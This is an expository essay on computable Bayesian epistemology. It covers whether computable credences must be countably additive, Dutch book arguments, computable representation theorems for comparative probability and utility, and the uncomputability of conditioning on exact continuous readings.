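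The same argument applies to every merely finitely additive probability P on all sets of natural numbers. If the sets Aₙ grow towards A, then for any m, all but finitely many of them contain the same tickets from 1 to m as A. If the machine writes an approximation to P(A) after reading m symbols, it writes the same one for those sets. Since we can ask for any accuracy, P(Aₙ) must tend to P(A), which would make P countably additive.

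Giving the agent a finite description of each set, instead of an endless list, does not make fair-lottery credences computable. Each Turing machine determines a set of numbers k such that the machine is still running after k steps. A short program that runs the machine for k steps decides whether k is in the set, so the program is a finite description of the set. If the machine never stops, the set contains every number and has credence 1. If the machine stops, the set is finite and has credence 0. A program that could compute lottery credences from such descriptions, even roughly, would therefore reveal whether any given machine stops, and no program can do that.

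### A gap in the general proof

Lopez-Wild's preprint gives the events the order topology instead of using membership lists. The open sets of this topology are built from "open rays". Each event U defines two rays, one of all the events that properly contain U and one of all the events that U properly contains. The proof relies on the claim that if events grow towards A, they eventually enter every ray that contains A.

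This claim is false for the lottery. Let U be the set of all tickets except ticket 7. The only set that properly contains U is the set of all tickets, so the ray above U has just one member. None of the sets {1, …, n} is in this ray, so they do not converge to the set of all tickets. Every set of natural numbers is an isolated point, because a few well-chosen rays have only that set in common. A topology with uncountably many isolated points has no countable basis, so the standard names that the proof needs do not exist for the full order topology.

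The names that the preprint actually describes use only rays whose end-points are finite or cofinite sets, of which there are countably many. With these names the theorem has a counterexample. Take the algebra of finite and cofinite sets of tickets, which can be built from the single tickets. Every finite set lies inside a larger finite set, and every cofinite set contains a smaller cofinite set, so the name of a set must eventually list a ray that shows whether the set is finite or cofinite. A machine can wait for such a ray and then write 0 if the set is finite and 1 if it is cofinite. The probability it computes is finitely but not countably additive. The preprint's explanation of why the lottery machine fails uses a name for the set of all tickets that omits every such ray.

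Naming sets by membership lists is enough to establish the theorem for probabilities on all sets of natural numbers, including de Finetti's lottery. It is not enough for every countably generated algebra, because some algebras have other reasonable systems of names. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Lopez-Wild describes the theorem as "a simple result" that "there are no computable finitely additive probability measures". That claim requires at least that the measures be merely finitely additive and that the names not contain too much information about the sets.

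### Lotteries that a computer can handle

In a richer example, a computable agent considers only sets whose membership lists of 0s and 1s eventually repeat, such as the even numbers, or the multiples of 3 apart from 6 and 9. It can name each set by a finite string that gives the list's irregular beginning and then the repeating block. Its credence in a set is the proportion of 1s in the block. The even numbers have the block 01 and so get credence 1/2, and the multiples of 3 have the block 001 and get 1/3. A single ticket has the block 0 and gets credence 0, and the set of all tickets has the block 1 and gets credence 1.

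These sets form an algebra. To combine two of them, the agent rewrites both with blocks of the same length and compares the blocks symbol by symbol. The credences add correctly for any two exclusive sets and can be computed with simple arithmetic. But they are not countably additive, since every ticket has credence 0. They agree with all three of Schirokauer and Kadane's definitions of "uniform".

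So a computable agent can consider the lottery fair and answer most of the questions an ordinary person would ask about it. It cannot have a credence in every set of tickets, or even in every set that a program can describe. The agent avoids the impossibility proof because it identifies each set by a name that gives the whole pattern in advance. People think of "the even numbers" in much the same way, without reading an endless list of members. For such an agent, countable additivity still rules out credences it could otherwise have.

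### What finite observations can show

Suppose an agent checks the tickets in order and records a stream of digits, 0 for each losing ticket and 1 for the winner. An agent with the fair-lottery credences is certain that any particular check will give 0, and also certain that a 1 will eventually appear. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) proves that a finitely additive probability with both certainties exists on all sets of streams, and that any such probability gives every event decided by finitely many checks the same value it would have if the stream 0000… were certain. An agent who believes in the fair lottery therefore has the same credences about every finite run of checks as one who is sure that no ticket will ever win. They would accept the same bets on those checks, and no finite run could give one of them a better record of prediction than the other.

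A prior on data streams must satisfy μ(σ) = μ(σ0) + μ(σ1). This rule requires only finite additivity, but by Carathéodory's theorem every prior that satisfies it extends to a countably additive measure. The theorem applies because a union of infinitely many mutually exclusive events, each decided by finitely many observations, is not itself decided by finitely many observations unless all but finitely many of the events are impossible.

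To see why, suppose that infinitely many of the events are possible and that together they make up such an event E. Then no finite number of them covers E. We can build a stream one bit at a time, choosing each bit so that no finite number of the events covers the part of E that begins with the bits chosen so far. At least one of the two bits works, because if finitely many events covered each half, finitely many would cover the whole. This stream belongs to E, so it must belong to one of the events on the list. Some finite beginning of the stream guarantees that event, so this one event covers the part of E that starts with that beginning. This contradicts how we chose the bits.

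In the lottery, the union of the events "the winner is ticket n" is not an event that finitely many checks can decide, because the stream 0000… belongs to none of these events. If the agent allows for the possibility that no ticket wins, credence 0 in every finite set of tickets is compatible with countable additivity, because the agent can assign the remaining credence of 1 to that possibility. The conflict arises only when the agent is also certain that some ticket wins. Computability does not settle what the credence that some ticket wins should be. A program could store either 0 or 1 for it and extend either choice to every combination of this event with finite observations.

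### Does the result give a norm?

By the theorem, any credences that are coherent and computable are countably additive. Lopez-Wild says this is "not a normative claim", but combines it with the principle that "ought" implies "can" to conclude that mere finite additivity is not a norm for limited agents. It also follows that limited agents should have countably additive credences, since they should be coherent.

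If a computable agent with credences in all sets of natural numbers is coherent, it already satisfies the positive norm, so the norm adds nothing to coherence. The negative conclusion is consistent with de Finetti's view. He held that merely finitely additive credences are permissible, not that anyone ought to have them, and a person may be permitted to do something she cannot do. The theorem shows that computable agents cannot use this permission on the full family of sets, but not that the permission is mistaken. They can use it on smaller families, such as the repeating sets, so a philosopher who wants to withdraw it needs an argument about rationality.

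*Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) gives an argument based on bets. Suppose an event is made up of infinitely many mutually exclusive parts, and an agent's credence p in the event is greater than the sum of its credences in the parts. A bookmaker sells the agent a £1 bet on the event for £p, and buys from the agent a £1 bet on each part, priced at the agent's credence in that part. If the event occurs, the agent collects £1 on the first bet and pays out £1 on the part that occurred. If it does not occur, no bet pays out. Either way, the agent loses the difference between £p and the total price of the bets on the parts. In the lottery, this loss is £1.

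Vann McGee showed that infinite sets of bets can also guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences are countably additive. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly. Bet 1 loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails. Bet 2 loses £4 if the first toss is tails, wins £12 if the first tail comes on the second toss, and is void otherwise. Bet 3 loses £12 if the first tail comes on the second toss, wins £32 if it comes on the third, and is void otherwise. The series continues in this pattern. Each bet has an expected profit of £1, but an agent who takes them all ends up £1 poorer whatever happens. If the first toss is tails, the agent wins £3 on bet 1 and loses £4 on bet 2. If the first toss is heads, it loses £1 on bet 1, and the loss on the next bet cancels any later win. Richard Pettigrew concluded that losing to infinitely many bets is no sign of irrationality.

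Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's bets should not count, because the expected profit from the first n bets is £n, which grows without limit, while the whole series is worth −£1. Lopez-Wild proposes to count only "mean-convergent" bets, for which the expected value of the first n bets tends to the expected value of them all, and claims that such bets can exploit an agent if and only if its credences are not countably additive.

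This test does not separate the agents as Lopez-Wild claims. By the lottery believer's own credences, the first n bets in the book against the lottery are worth £0 for every n, but the whole book is worth −£1, so it fails the test. A different book passes. For each n, the agent sells for nothing a bet that pays £1/n if ticket n wins. The expected loss is 0 at every stage and for the whole book, yet the agent is certain to lose something. A second agent has credence 1/2 that the lottery is fair and credence 1/2 that each ticket n has chance 1/2ⁿ. This agent's credences in the tickets add up to only 1/2, so they are not countably additive. But every ticket has positive credence, so any book that is certain to lose has a negative expected value for this agent. Since any finite set of bets at the agent's own prices is worth 0, no such book can be mean-convergent for this agent.

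A different restriction, which Lopez-Wild takes from unpublished notes by the statistician David Freedman, does work. It requires the agent's total gain or loss to stay below some fixed sum at every stage. The book against the lottery satisfies this, but McGee's series does not, because its stakes grow without limit. The restriction is reasonable, since no gambler or bookmaker has unlimited money. De Finetti can still reply, as he could from the start, that a rational person need not accept infinitely many bets together merely because each is acceptable. Bartha (2004) makes a related argument in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, that a slightly more general betting framework lets an agent give up countable additivity for the lottery.

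## Deriving computable credences from comparisons and preferences

Most people could probably say whether they think rain tomorrow is likelier than heads on the next coin toss, but not whether their credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.6345. Bayesians use representation theorems to derive numerical credences from comparisons like this. A representation theorem sets conditions on an agent's comparisons or choices, and proves that for any agent who meets them, some assignment of numbers fits those comparisons or choices. Bernard Koopman and I. J. Good took comparisons to be the more basic form of belief, and numbers to be a scale for measuring them. The classical theorems prove that the right numbers exist but give no general method for finding them, which Lopez-Wild supplies in *Computable Qualitative Probability*.

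### Which comparisons fit a probability

The agent must be able to rank any two events by likelihood, allowing ties. The ranking must be transitive, with the impossible event at the bottom and the certain event at the top. It must also respect addition. Suppose B₁ and B₂ cannot both happen, B₁ is at least as likely as A₁, and B₂ is at least as likely as A₂. Then "B₁ or B₂" must be at least as likely as "A₁ or A₂", and strictly more likely if either B is strictly more likely than its A. A probability function P represents the ranking if P(A) ≤ P(B) exactly when B is at least as likely as A.

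These conditions do not determine exact credences. If an agent's only opinion about the weather is that rain is likelier than no rain, any credence in rain above 1/2 and below 1 fits. The theorem also requires the ranking to be atomless, meaning that any event likelier than the impossible event divides into two parts that are each likelier than the impossible event. The agent can then narrow the range by comparing rain with ever less likely events.

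Another condition, monotone continuity, requires that if events A₁, A₂, A₃, … grow towards an event A, and none of them is more likely than an event B, then A is not more likely than B either. Someone who believes in de Finetti's fair lottery violates both this condition and countable additivity.

Villegas proved in 1964 that exactly one probability represents a ranking that meets all these conditions, and that this probability is countably additive. He showed that every event divides into two equally likely parts. Repeatedly halving the certain event gives 2, 4, 8 and more equally likely pieces, which can be lined up as a scale from 0 to 1. Each event is exactly as likely as one initial stretch of the scale, and the length of that stretch is the event's probability. The proof shows that the halves and the matching stretch exist, but not how to find them.

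### How a program finds the numbers

Lopez-Wild adds two conditions. First, a countable family of simple events must generate all the others, and a program must be able to combine simple events with "and", "or" and "not". For data streams, the simple events could be the basic sets and their finite combinations. Second, given any simple event, a program must be able to list all the simple events that the agent thinks strictly less likely and all those she thinks strictly more likely.

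The program does not have to report ties. No program can always determine whether two computable numbers are equal, so many agents with computable credences could not report their ties. But they can all list their strict comparisons, because if P(A) is less than P(B), good enough approximations will eventually show it.

To halve an event, the program divides it into three parts, with each of the first two less likely than the rest of the event and therefore less than half as likely as the whole. The program then moves most of the third part into the first two, leaving a remainder at most half as likely as the previous one. As it repeats this step, the remainder's probability shrinks towards 0 and the other two parts grow towards exact halves. The halves may not be simple events, but the program can list the simple events that make them up, which is enough to compare them with simple events.

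Repeated halving produces 2ⁿ equally likely pieces for any n, and the program estimates a credence by finding how many pieces together are about as likely as the event. Lopez-Wild proves that the resulting probability is computable and that a single procedure derives it from the agent's comparisons.

The preprint assumes in places that the program can recognise exact ties. The program cannot always do this, because an unfinished comparison may be a tie or a close comparison that needs more time. The theorem still holds, because the program can search for a slightly unequal division wherever the proof uses a tie.

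### Bracketing the credence in rain

An agent who also thinks about tosses of a fair coin already has a set of equally probable outcomes. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6, though no one has calculated it.

| Coin event | Chance | Her judgement | Credence in rain is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | 1/2 | Rain is likelier | 1/2 and 1 |
| At least one head in two tosses | 3/4 | Rain is less likely | 1/2 and 3/4 |
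| First toss heads, or tails then two heads | 5/8 | Rain is less likely | 1/2 and 5/8 |
| First toss heads, or tails then three heads | 9/16 | Rain is likelier | 9/16 and 5/8 |

Each comparison halves the interval, so after n comparisons it has width 1/2ⁿ, and its midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the true credence. After four comparisons the estimate is 19/32, or about 0.594, with an error of at most 1/32. Ten comparisons reduce the maximum error to 1/2048. The third comparison distinguishes a credence of 60% from one of 63.45%.

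If her credence were exactly 5/8, the third comparison would never finish. The program can avoid this by comparing rain with all the multiples of 1/8 in parallel and stopping when at most one comparison is unfinished. If only the comparison with 5/8 is still running, the credence is between 4/8 and 6/8. The program can then return 5/8, which is off by less than 1/8 whether or not there is a tie. With multiples of 1/2ⁿ this takes nearly 2ⁿ comparisons instead of n, but the theory sets no limit on running time.

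### Utilities from choices between gambles

Economists face a similar problem with utility, the number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks what it means to say that an outcome has utility 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered with a representation theorem about gambles with known chances. The theorem assumes that the agent ranks all gambles transitively. It also assumes that if she prefers gamble Q to gamble P, she prefers a coin toss between Q and a third gamble R to a toss of the same coin between P and R, whether or not the coin is fair. Finally, it assumes that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another, so if she ranks Q strictly between P and R, some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and another is better.

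For gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, preferences meet these conditions exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. The expected value is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their chances. To find the utility function, we can give £0 utility 0 and £100 utility 1. Suppose the agent prefers £50 for certain to a 1/2 chance of £100, but prefers a 3/4 chance of £100 to the £50. The utility of £50 is then between 1/2 and 3/4. The classical proof shows that there is exactly one chance of £100 that she would value the same as the £50, but it does not compute that chance.

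*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, *Synthese*, 2025) gives conditions under which a program can compute an agent's utility function. The theorem covers infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money, and all probability distributions over them. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes from a fixed list, and the chance of each is a fraction. The main assumption is that, for each simple gamble, a program can list the gambles the agent strictly prefers to it and those she thinks strictly worse. The program lists them as small regions of similar gambles, so a close enough approximation to a gamble in either group shows that it belongs there. If the preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, a computable utility function represents them. Even if no program can compute the agent's preferences, a machine that could consult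 them could compute her utilities.

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same uncomputable positive number gives an uncomputable utility function for the same preferences. The theorem guarantees only that the utilities are computable on some scale. The scale of credences is fixed because the certain event always has credence 1.

The assumption about preferences requires utilities to be bounded, so it excludes an agent who values every extra pound equally, without limit. For such an agent, a gamble with a 1/n chance of winning £n², and otherwise nothing, is worth £n on average, but it gets closer to a certainty of nothing as n grows. However closely a program approximated "nothing for certain", it could not rule out that the option was one of these gambles, so it could never confirm that the agent would rather have £1.

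This problem disappears if prizes can only be between £0 and £1,000. Lopez-Wild proves that every computable utility function on a limited range like this gives preferences that satisfy the assumption, but leaves open whether the same is true on unlimited ranges. On unlimited ranges, the result still holds for bounded utility functions, because the proof uses the limited range only to find a bound, but it fails for the agent who values every pound equally.

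Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, had already proved a similar result for preferences between bundles of goods. Every computable preference has a computable utility function, and every computable utility function gives a computable preference. They could not use Gérard Debreu's standard construction because it relies on indifference, which programs generally cannot compute. Instead, they used only strict preferences, as Lopez-Wild later did. Such theorems do not automatically have computable versions. Bridges and Richman (1991) had published a counterexample to a computable version of Debreu's theorem in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* ("recursive" is an older word for computable).

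Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent knows the chances, so it does not explain her credence in something like an election result. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both her credences and her utilities from her preferences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states that preferences satisfy Savage's axioms exactly when they fit a unique finitely additive probability and a bounded utility function. Lopez-Wild lists a computable version of Savage's theorem as future work. One obstacle is that Savage's axioms allow credences in every set of states that are only finitely additive, including credences that no program can compute. A computable version would probably need an extra continuity condition or a smaller family of events.

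### What it means to have computable credences

Philosophers who give an agent a computable prior do not usually say what makes it true that she has one. For Lopez-Wild, it is true because her comparisons satisfy the axioms and a program could list the strict ones, so we do not need to find a program for probabilities in her head. This gives the claim a psychological meaning, since comparisons are judgements that people make and that psychologists can ask about.

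How much this establishes depends on what credences are. Behaviourists about credence and utility, in Lopez-Wild's sense, think that these numbers only summarise an agent's preferences, so for them it is enough that an observer could compute the numbers. Mentalists think that credences are real psychological states that may guide what the agent does. They can accept that she could in principle compute a probability from her comparisons, but still ask whether anything in her mind corresponds to it. We cannot tell from the ranking alone. If P represents her comparisons, so does the square of P, because squaring preserves the order of numbers from 0 to 1. The square is also computable, but it does not obey the addition rule. The theorem picks out one computable probability only once we have decided that the scale should be a probability.

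The result also gives only a limited answer to the complaint about precision. Someone whose evidence does not favour 60% over 63.45% may have no opinion on whether rain is likelier than a coin event with chance 5/8, but the axioms require her to judge one likelier or both equally likely. If her comparisons stop at the third row of the table, they support only an interval from 1/2 to 3/4. An observer waiting for her answer could not tell whether she has no view, regards the two events as equally likely, or needs more time.

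Lopez-Wild says that one can check empirically whether an agent's judgements satisfy the axioms, but such tests have limits too. A psychologist who asks finitely many questions can find that an agent violates the addition condition, but can never confirm that she always obeys it. Monotone continuity concerns infinite sequences, so no finite set of answers could even violate it. Statisticians who are unsure which prior represents their beliefs may prefer the method in Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors*, which is based on tests of randomness.

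### Betting and accuracy

Lopez-Wild wrote in the 2024 preprint on computable Bayesian epistemology that neither Dutch book arguments, which show that incoherent credences lead to a sure loss, nor arguments from expected accuracy had computable versions yet. The abstract of Lopez-Wild's 2026 dissertation lists the two representation theorems but no computable Dutch book or expected accuracy theorem.

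Parts of both arguments carry over easily. If a program computes an agent's credences in simple events and those credences break the addition rule, a second program can detect this by calculating them more and more precisely. It can then find a finite set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss.

The agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation can become more accurate, whether or not the proposition is true, by lowering both credences by 0.025. The new credences, 0.725 and 0.275, add to 1. One common measure of inaccuracy adds the squared differences between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. By this measure, the agent's inaccuracy falls from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if the proposition is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it is false. A program can make the same kind of correction for any finite list of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities.

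If an agent has coherent credences in only some events, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that they can be extended to the rest, but there may be no computable extension. There is a program that lists finite strings such that every computable data stream begins with one of them, but some uncomputable streams do not. Suppose an agent gives credence 0 to the basic set of every string on the list. Her credences are coherent because they fit the prior of someone who is certain of a particular stream that begins with no string on the list.

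No computable prior agrees with these credences. If one did, a program could start from the empty string and repeatedly add a bit that keeps the string's probability above 0. Every string on the list has probability 0, so the program would compute a stream that avoids the list, which is impossible. Thus an agent's credences can be computable and safe from every finite Dutch book even though no program can extend them to a full prior.

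## Updating on evidence when conditional probabilities cannot be computed

An agent with a computable prior that learns A must update its credence in B. If P(A) is above 0 and a program can compute both P(A) and P(A and B), a second program can divide P(A and B) by P(A), as Conditionalization requires, so the new credence is a computable number. This method does not work when no program can compute P(A), or when A is an exact measurement with probability 0.

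### Evidence with positive probability

Dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose P(A) is about 0.01, and the agent has calculated both P(A) and P(A and B) to within e. An error of e in P(A and B) changes the quotient P(A and B)/P(A) by about 100e. An error of e in P(A) changes it by at most about another 100e, because P(A and B) is no larger than P(A). To get the new credence to within 0.001, the agent therefore needs both old credences to within about 0.000005.

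The agent can't choose this accuracy until it knows roughly how small P(A) is. It can find out by calculating P(A) more and more precisely until the result exceeds the margin of error, but this search never ends if P(A) is exactly 0. No algorithm can always recognise 0 from approximations, even with the program that produces them. For example, running a machine step by step is enough to approximate a number that is 1/2ᵏ if the machine stops at step k and 0 if it never stops. Recognising whether that number is 0 would reveal whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can determine for every machine. The agent avoids this difficulty for finite strings of observations if its prior gives them all positive probability.

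Evidence can also have a positive probability that no program can compute. In an earlier example, E was the event that a series of fair coin tosses begins with k 0s and then a 1, for some k such that machine k stops. Suppose machine 0 stops, and the agent learns E and nothing else. Its new credence that the first toss gave 1 should be 1/2 divided by P(E). A program that could compute this credence could also compute P(E), which is impossible. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, exclude such cases with a condition on the evidence. One program must be able to confirm the evidence when it is true, and another must be able to refute it when it is false, apart from exceptions with a total probability of 0. E does not meet this condition, because no program can identify every machine that never stops without wrongly including some that do.

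### Learning an exact value

Suppose the evidence is the exact position of a pointer on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, each exact position has probability 0, and the ratio formula gives 0/0.

Bayesians handle this with densities. A density measures how much probability lies near each value, and the probability of an interval is the area under the density over that interval. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in a hypothesis H. If H is false, the pointer has density 1 everywhere, but if H is true, it has density 2x at position x, so higher readings are more likely. If the agent learns only that the reading lies between 0.89 and 0.91, the ratio formula gives H a credence of 0.036/(0.036 + 0.02), or 9/14. Every shorter interval centred on 0.9 also gives 9/14, so this is the natural credence after the exact reading 0.9. For a reading of x, the same reasoning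 gives 2x/(2x + 1).

In 1933, Andrei Kolmogorov gave a general definition of conditional probability using a function f that assigns a credence in H to every reading. The function counts as a conditional probability if, for every set S of readings, the integral of f over S, weighted by the probability of the readings, equals the probability that H is true and the reading is in S. A theorem of measure theory guarantees that such a function exists. But changing f at one reading of probability 0 does not change any of these integrals, so the definition alone does not settle what to believe after such a reading. If some version of f is continuous and every interval of readings has positive probability, that version is the only continuous one, and statisticians can use its values. A conditional distribution provides such a function for every hypothesis at once.

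Some conditional probabilities have no continuous version. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks a fraction from a numbered list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and so on. If it lands tails, she picks a point between 0 and 1, with all points equally likely. An agent who learns the exact number should be certain of heads if it is a fraction and certain of tails if it is not. Every interval contains numbers of both kinds, so no approximation to the number shows which kind it is. Computable functions are continuous, so no program can compute the agent's new credence. A program can still guess correctly with high probability by answering "heads" when the number is extremely close to one of the first thousand fractions and "tails" otherwise. Including more fractions and requiring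 the number to be closer to one of them can make the probability of a mistake arbitrarily small.

### How one reading can encode the halting problem

In their central theorem, Ackerman and colleagues describe two quantities that a program can generate at random. Computing the conditional distribution of one given the other would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding for every machine whether it ever stops.

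1. Pick a machine at random, choosing machine n with probability 4/5ⁿ⁺¹.
2. Generate a number X between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin for each binary digit, while running the chosen machine one step at a time.
3. If the machine stops at step k, use a biased coin for digit k, which gives 0 with probability 2/3. Use fair coins for all the other digits.

An agent who knows how this process works has a computable prior. To find the probability that the process picks machine n and that X begins with a given string of j digits, a program runs machine n for j steps. If the machine has not stopped in time to affect these digits, the probability is 4/5ⁿ⁺¹ × 1/2ʲ. If it has, one of the factors of 1/2 becomes 2/3 or 1/3. The result does not depend on whether the machine would stop later.

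Suppose the agent then learns that X is exactly 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. It wants to know which machine the process picked. A machine that never stops gives X a density of 1 everywhere. A machine that stops at step k gives X a density of 4/3 at numbers whose kth digit is 0, and 2/3 at numbers whose kth digit is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let aₙ be three times the density that machine n gives at 1/3. Then aₙ is 3 if machine n never stops, and otherwise 4 or 2. By Bayes' rule, the new credence in machine n is aₙ/5ⁿ divided by the total

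T = a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + …

A program that computed T could solve the halting problem. The terms after a₀ add up to between 0.5 and 1, so T lies between 2.5 and 3 if a₀ is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if a₀ is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if a₀ is 4. An approximation of T to within 0.2 therefore determines a₀. Subtracting a₀ from T and multiplying by 5 gives a number that determines a₁ in the same way, and so on for every machine. Since no program can solve the halting problem, T is uncomputable. The new credence in machine n is aₙ/5ⁿ divided by T, where aₙ is 2, 3 or 4, so a program that computed even one of these credences could be used to compute T. So no program can compute any of the new credences, even though the prior is computable and the evidence is a simple fraction.

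Ackerman and colleagues prove that, for each n, no program that reads the digits of X can compute the correct credence in machine n on any set of readings with probability above 5/6. In this construction the credences are continuous except at numbers whose binary digits end, such as 3/8, so the failure does not come from jumps like those in the example with fractions. A second construction spreads out the bias so that the credences vary smoothly everywhere, and no program can compute those credences either.

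If the agent sees the digits of X one at a time, it can compute every update. After j digits, it treats each machine that has not affected those digits as one that never stops. Its credences approach the correct values for the complete number, but no program can calculate how many digits are enough for a given accuracy, because such a program would make T computable.

### How hard conditioning is in general

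A program meant to condition any computable prior on any reading would face a further difficulty. However much of the prior it has examined, what it has seen is also compatible with a slightly different prior that gives the exact reading a tiny positive probability and makes any credences one likes the correct new ones. Ackerman and colleagues use this observation to prove a limit on any general conditioning program that never states anything false. For any computable prior and computable reading, one can write a program for that prior from which the conditioning program will never derive any informative fact about the new credences.

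Mathematicians call a family of conditional distributions, one for each reading, a disintegration. *On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) shows that, for priors with a unique continuous disintegration, computing it is exactly as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence of data streams without knowing how fast the sequence converges. A program could compute any such disintegration with one use of a device that finds these limits, and could find any such limit with one use of a device that computes these disintegrations.

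One direction follows from the method used for the reading of 0.9, in which the agent conditions on smaller and smaller intervals around the reading and takes the limit. Each interval has positive probability, and the update on it is computable if the endpoints are suitably chosen, so the agent needs the device only to take the limit.

The proof in the other direction gives the agent two hypotheses for each machine m, each with prior credence 1/2ᵐ⁺². If machine m never stops, both hypotheses make every reading equally likely. If it stops at step k, their densities are the waves 1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πx) and 1 − cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πx). The waves are finer the longer the machine takes to stop, and they average 1 over any interval that contains a whole number of them. A program can therefore compute the prior without knowing whether the machine will stop. If it does stop, the first density is 2 at 0 and the second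 is 0, so a reading of exactly 0 doubles the agent's credence in the first hypothesis. If it never stops, that reading leaves the credence unchanged. Each new credence is a simple fraction that some program can return, but no single program computes them all.

### Evidence that programs can handle

Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is still computable in many ordinary cases. One is when the evidence is discrete, such as the number on a digital display. If a program can tell the possible readings apart, and each has positive probability, a single program can compute the conditional distribution given any of them. It can do this by generating cases at random from the prior and keeping only those in which the simulated reading matches the actual one. If the reading has probability 0.01, the program keeps about one case in a hundred.

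Conditioning on a continuous quantity is computable if a single program computes the density of the evidence given each hypothesis, and the density is positive and never exceeds a fixed bound. The program can then apply Bayes' rule, as in the example of H and the pointer. In the halting construction, the densities exist and are bounded, but no single program computes them all, because the density for machine n depends on whether machine n halts.

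Noise can also make conditioning computable. Suppose an instrument measures a true value u with a random error that is independent of everything the agent wants to learn about. If the error has density p, a reading of x has density p(x − u). The agent can compute its new credences if p is computable and bounded, even if it could not have computed them after learning u itself. The normal distribution satisfies these conditions. Adding such an error to X in the halting construction lets the agent compute its credences about which machine the process picked.

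Another positive result covers observations whose order does not matter. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. After three reds in four draws, in any order, the probability of red on the next draw is 4/6. De Finetti proved that predictions that ignore order in this way match those of an agent who is unsure of the bias of a coin. In the urn example, that agent starts out treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Freer and Roy (2009), in *Computable de Finetti measures*, proved that the predictions are computable exactly when the prior over biases is, and gave a method for converting one into the other. In later work, they showed how to compute updated credences about the bias from the observations.

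### What happens to the norm

Lopez-Wild cites the theorem of Ackerman, Freer and Roy as evidence that Conditionalization is not always computable. A computable agent should still follow the norm when it can, which includes updating on any finite string of observations to which it gave positive credence.

Updating can be uncomputable even for a single agent with a fixed prior and fixed evidence. In the halting construction, the agent receives the reading 1/3, and no program, even one written only for that prior and reading, can compute the credences it should then have. If "ought" implies "can", that agent has no duty to have them. A strict defender of Conditionalization could reply that the norm, as the ratio formula expresses it, never applied to evidence with probability 0. That defends the formula, but Conditionalization then gives no guidance to someone who learns the exact value of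 a continuous quantity, and statisticians often model data as exact values of this kind.

A more practical reply is that nobody learns such values. Real instruments round their readings or add noise, and in both cases the positive results usually apply. The reply is especially strong for computable agents, because a machine that reads a number digit by digit has read only finitely many digits at any point. It could still receive a finite sentence such as "X is exactly 1/3", but if it gave positive credence to hearing that sentence, it can use the ratio formula to condition on having heard it.

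Schoenfield gives an independent argument for conditioning on what one heard. *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* proves that the policy that maximizes expected accuracy is to condition on the proposition that one has learned P, not on P itself. For someone reading a digital display, this means conditioning on the fact that the display showed 0.33, which has positive probability. The policy also helps with the event E. Suppose a friend sees where the first 1 falls, runs the matching machine, and reports that it has stopped. If the agent knows how fast the friend works, it learns that the machine stopped within a certain number of steps, and a program can compute the probability of that event.

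The reply requires the agent to have a computable prior for how its instruments and informants make mistakes, and the result about noise requires the errors to be independent of what the agent is investigating. Noise also cannot be used as a general way to approximate the update on an exact reading. Ackerman and colleagues point out that, in their construction, the credences approach the exact ones as the noise shrinks, but no program can calculate how little noise is enough for a given accuracy. This is a problem for a statistician who treats the noise as negligible, but not for an agent whose evidence really is noisy, since the credences it computes are the right ones for that evidence. Similarly, the designers of probabilistic programming languages, in which users write statistical models as programs, cannot offer a command that conditions every such model on exact data. The reply succeeds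 for agents who learn from finite observations, although an exact update may still take too long to be practical.

### Choosing a replacement rule

Lopez-Wild asks which update rule a computable agent should use where Conditionalization fails, and how to measure whether one rule is better than another, but leaves both questions open. An obvious candidate is to round the reading to a fixed number of binary digits and condition on the rounded value. According to the essay *Radical Probabilism*, an agent must conditionalize on what it observes if it becomes certain of the observation and its credences conditional on the observation do not change. An agent that uses the rounding rule becomes certain only of the interval that contains the reading, not of the exact reading.

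Richard Jeffrey's rule applies even when the agent is uncertain of its evidence. Suppose the agent in the example of H and the pointer glances at the scale and ends up with credence 0.8 that the pointer is in the top quarter and 0.2 that it is in the quarter below. Its credence in H would be 7/11 if it were sure of the top quarter and 5/9 if it were sure of the quarter below. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average, 0.8 × 7/11 + 0.2 × 5/9, or about 0.62. The new credence is also computable if there are finitely many intervals, each with positive and computable probability, and the weights are computable.

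Expected accuracy is a natural way to compare such rules. According to *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), the standard defence of Conditionalization is that, before the evidence arrives, an agent should expect conditionalizing to make them more accurate than any other rule would. The paper's own argument uses dominance, in which one option beats another if it is more accurate whatever happens. Dominance can eliminate a bad rule, but it does not measure how much better one surviving rule is than another. *Updating for Externalists* offers a closer model for computable agents. It concerns people who may be unsure what their evidence is, and selects the update with the highest expected accuracy among those available to them. For a computable agent, the available rules would be the computable ones.

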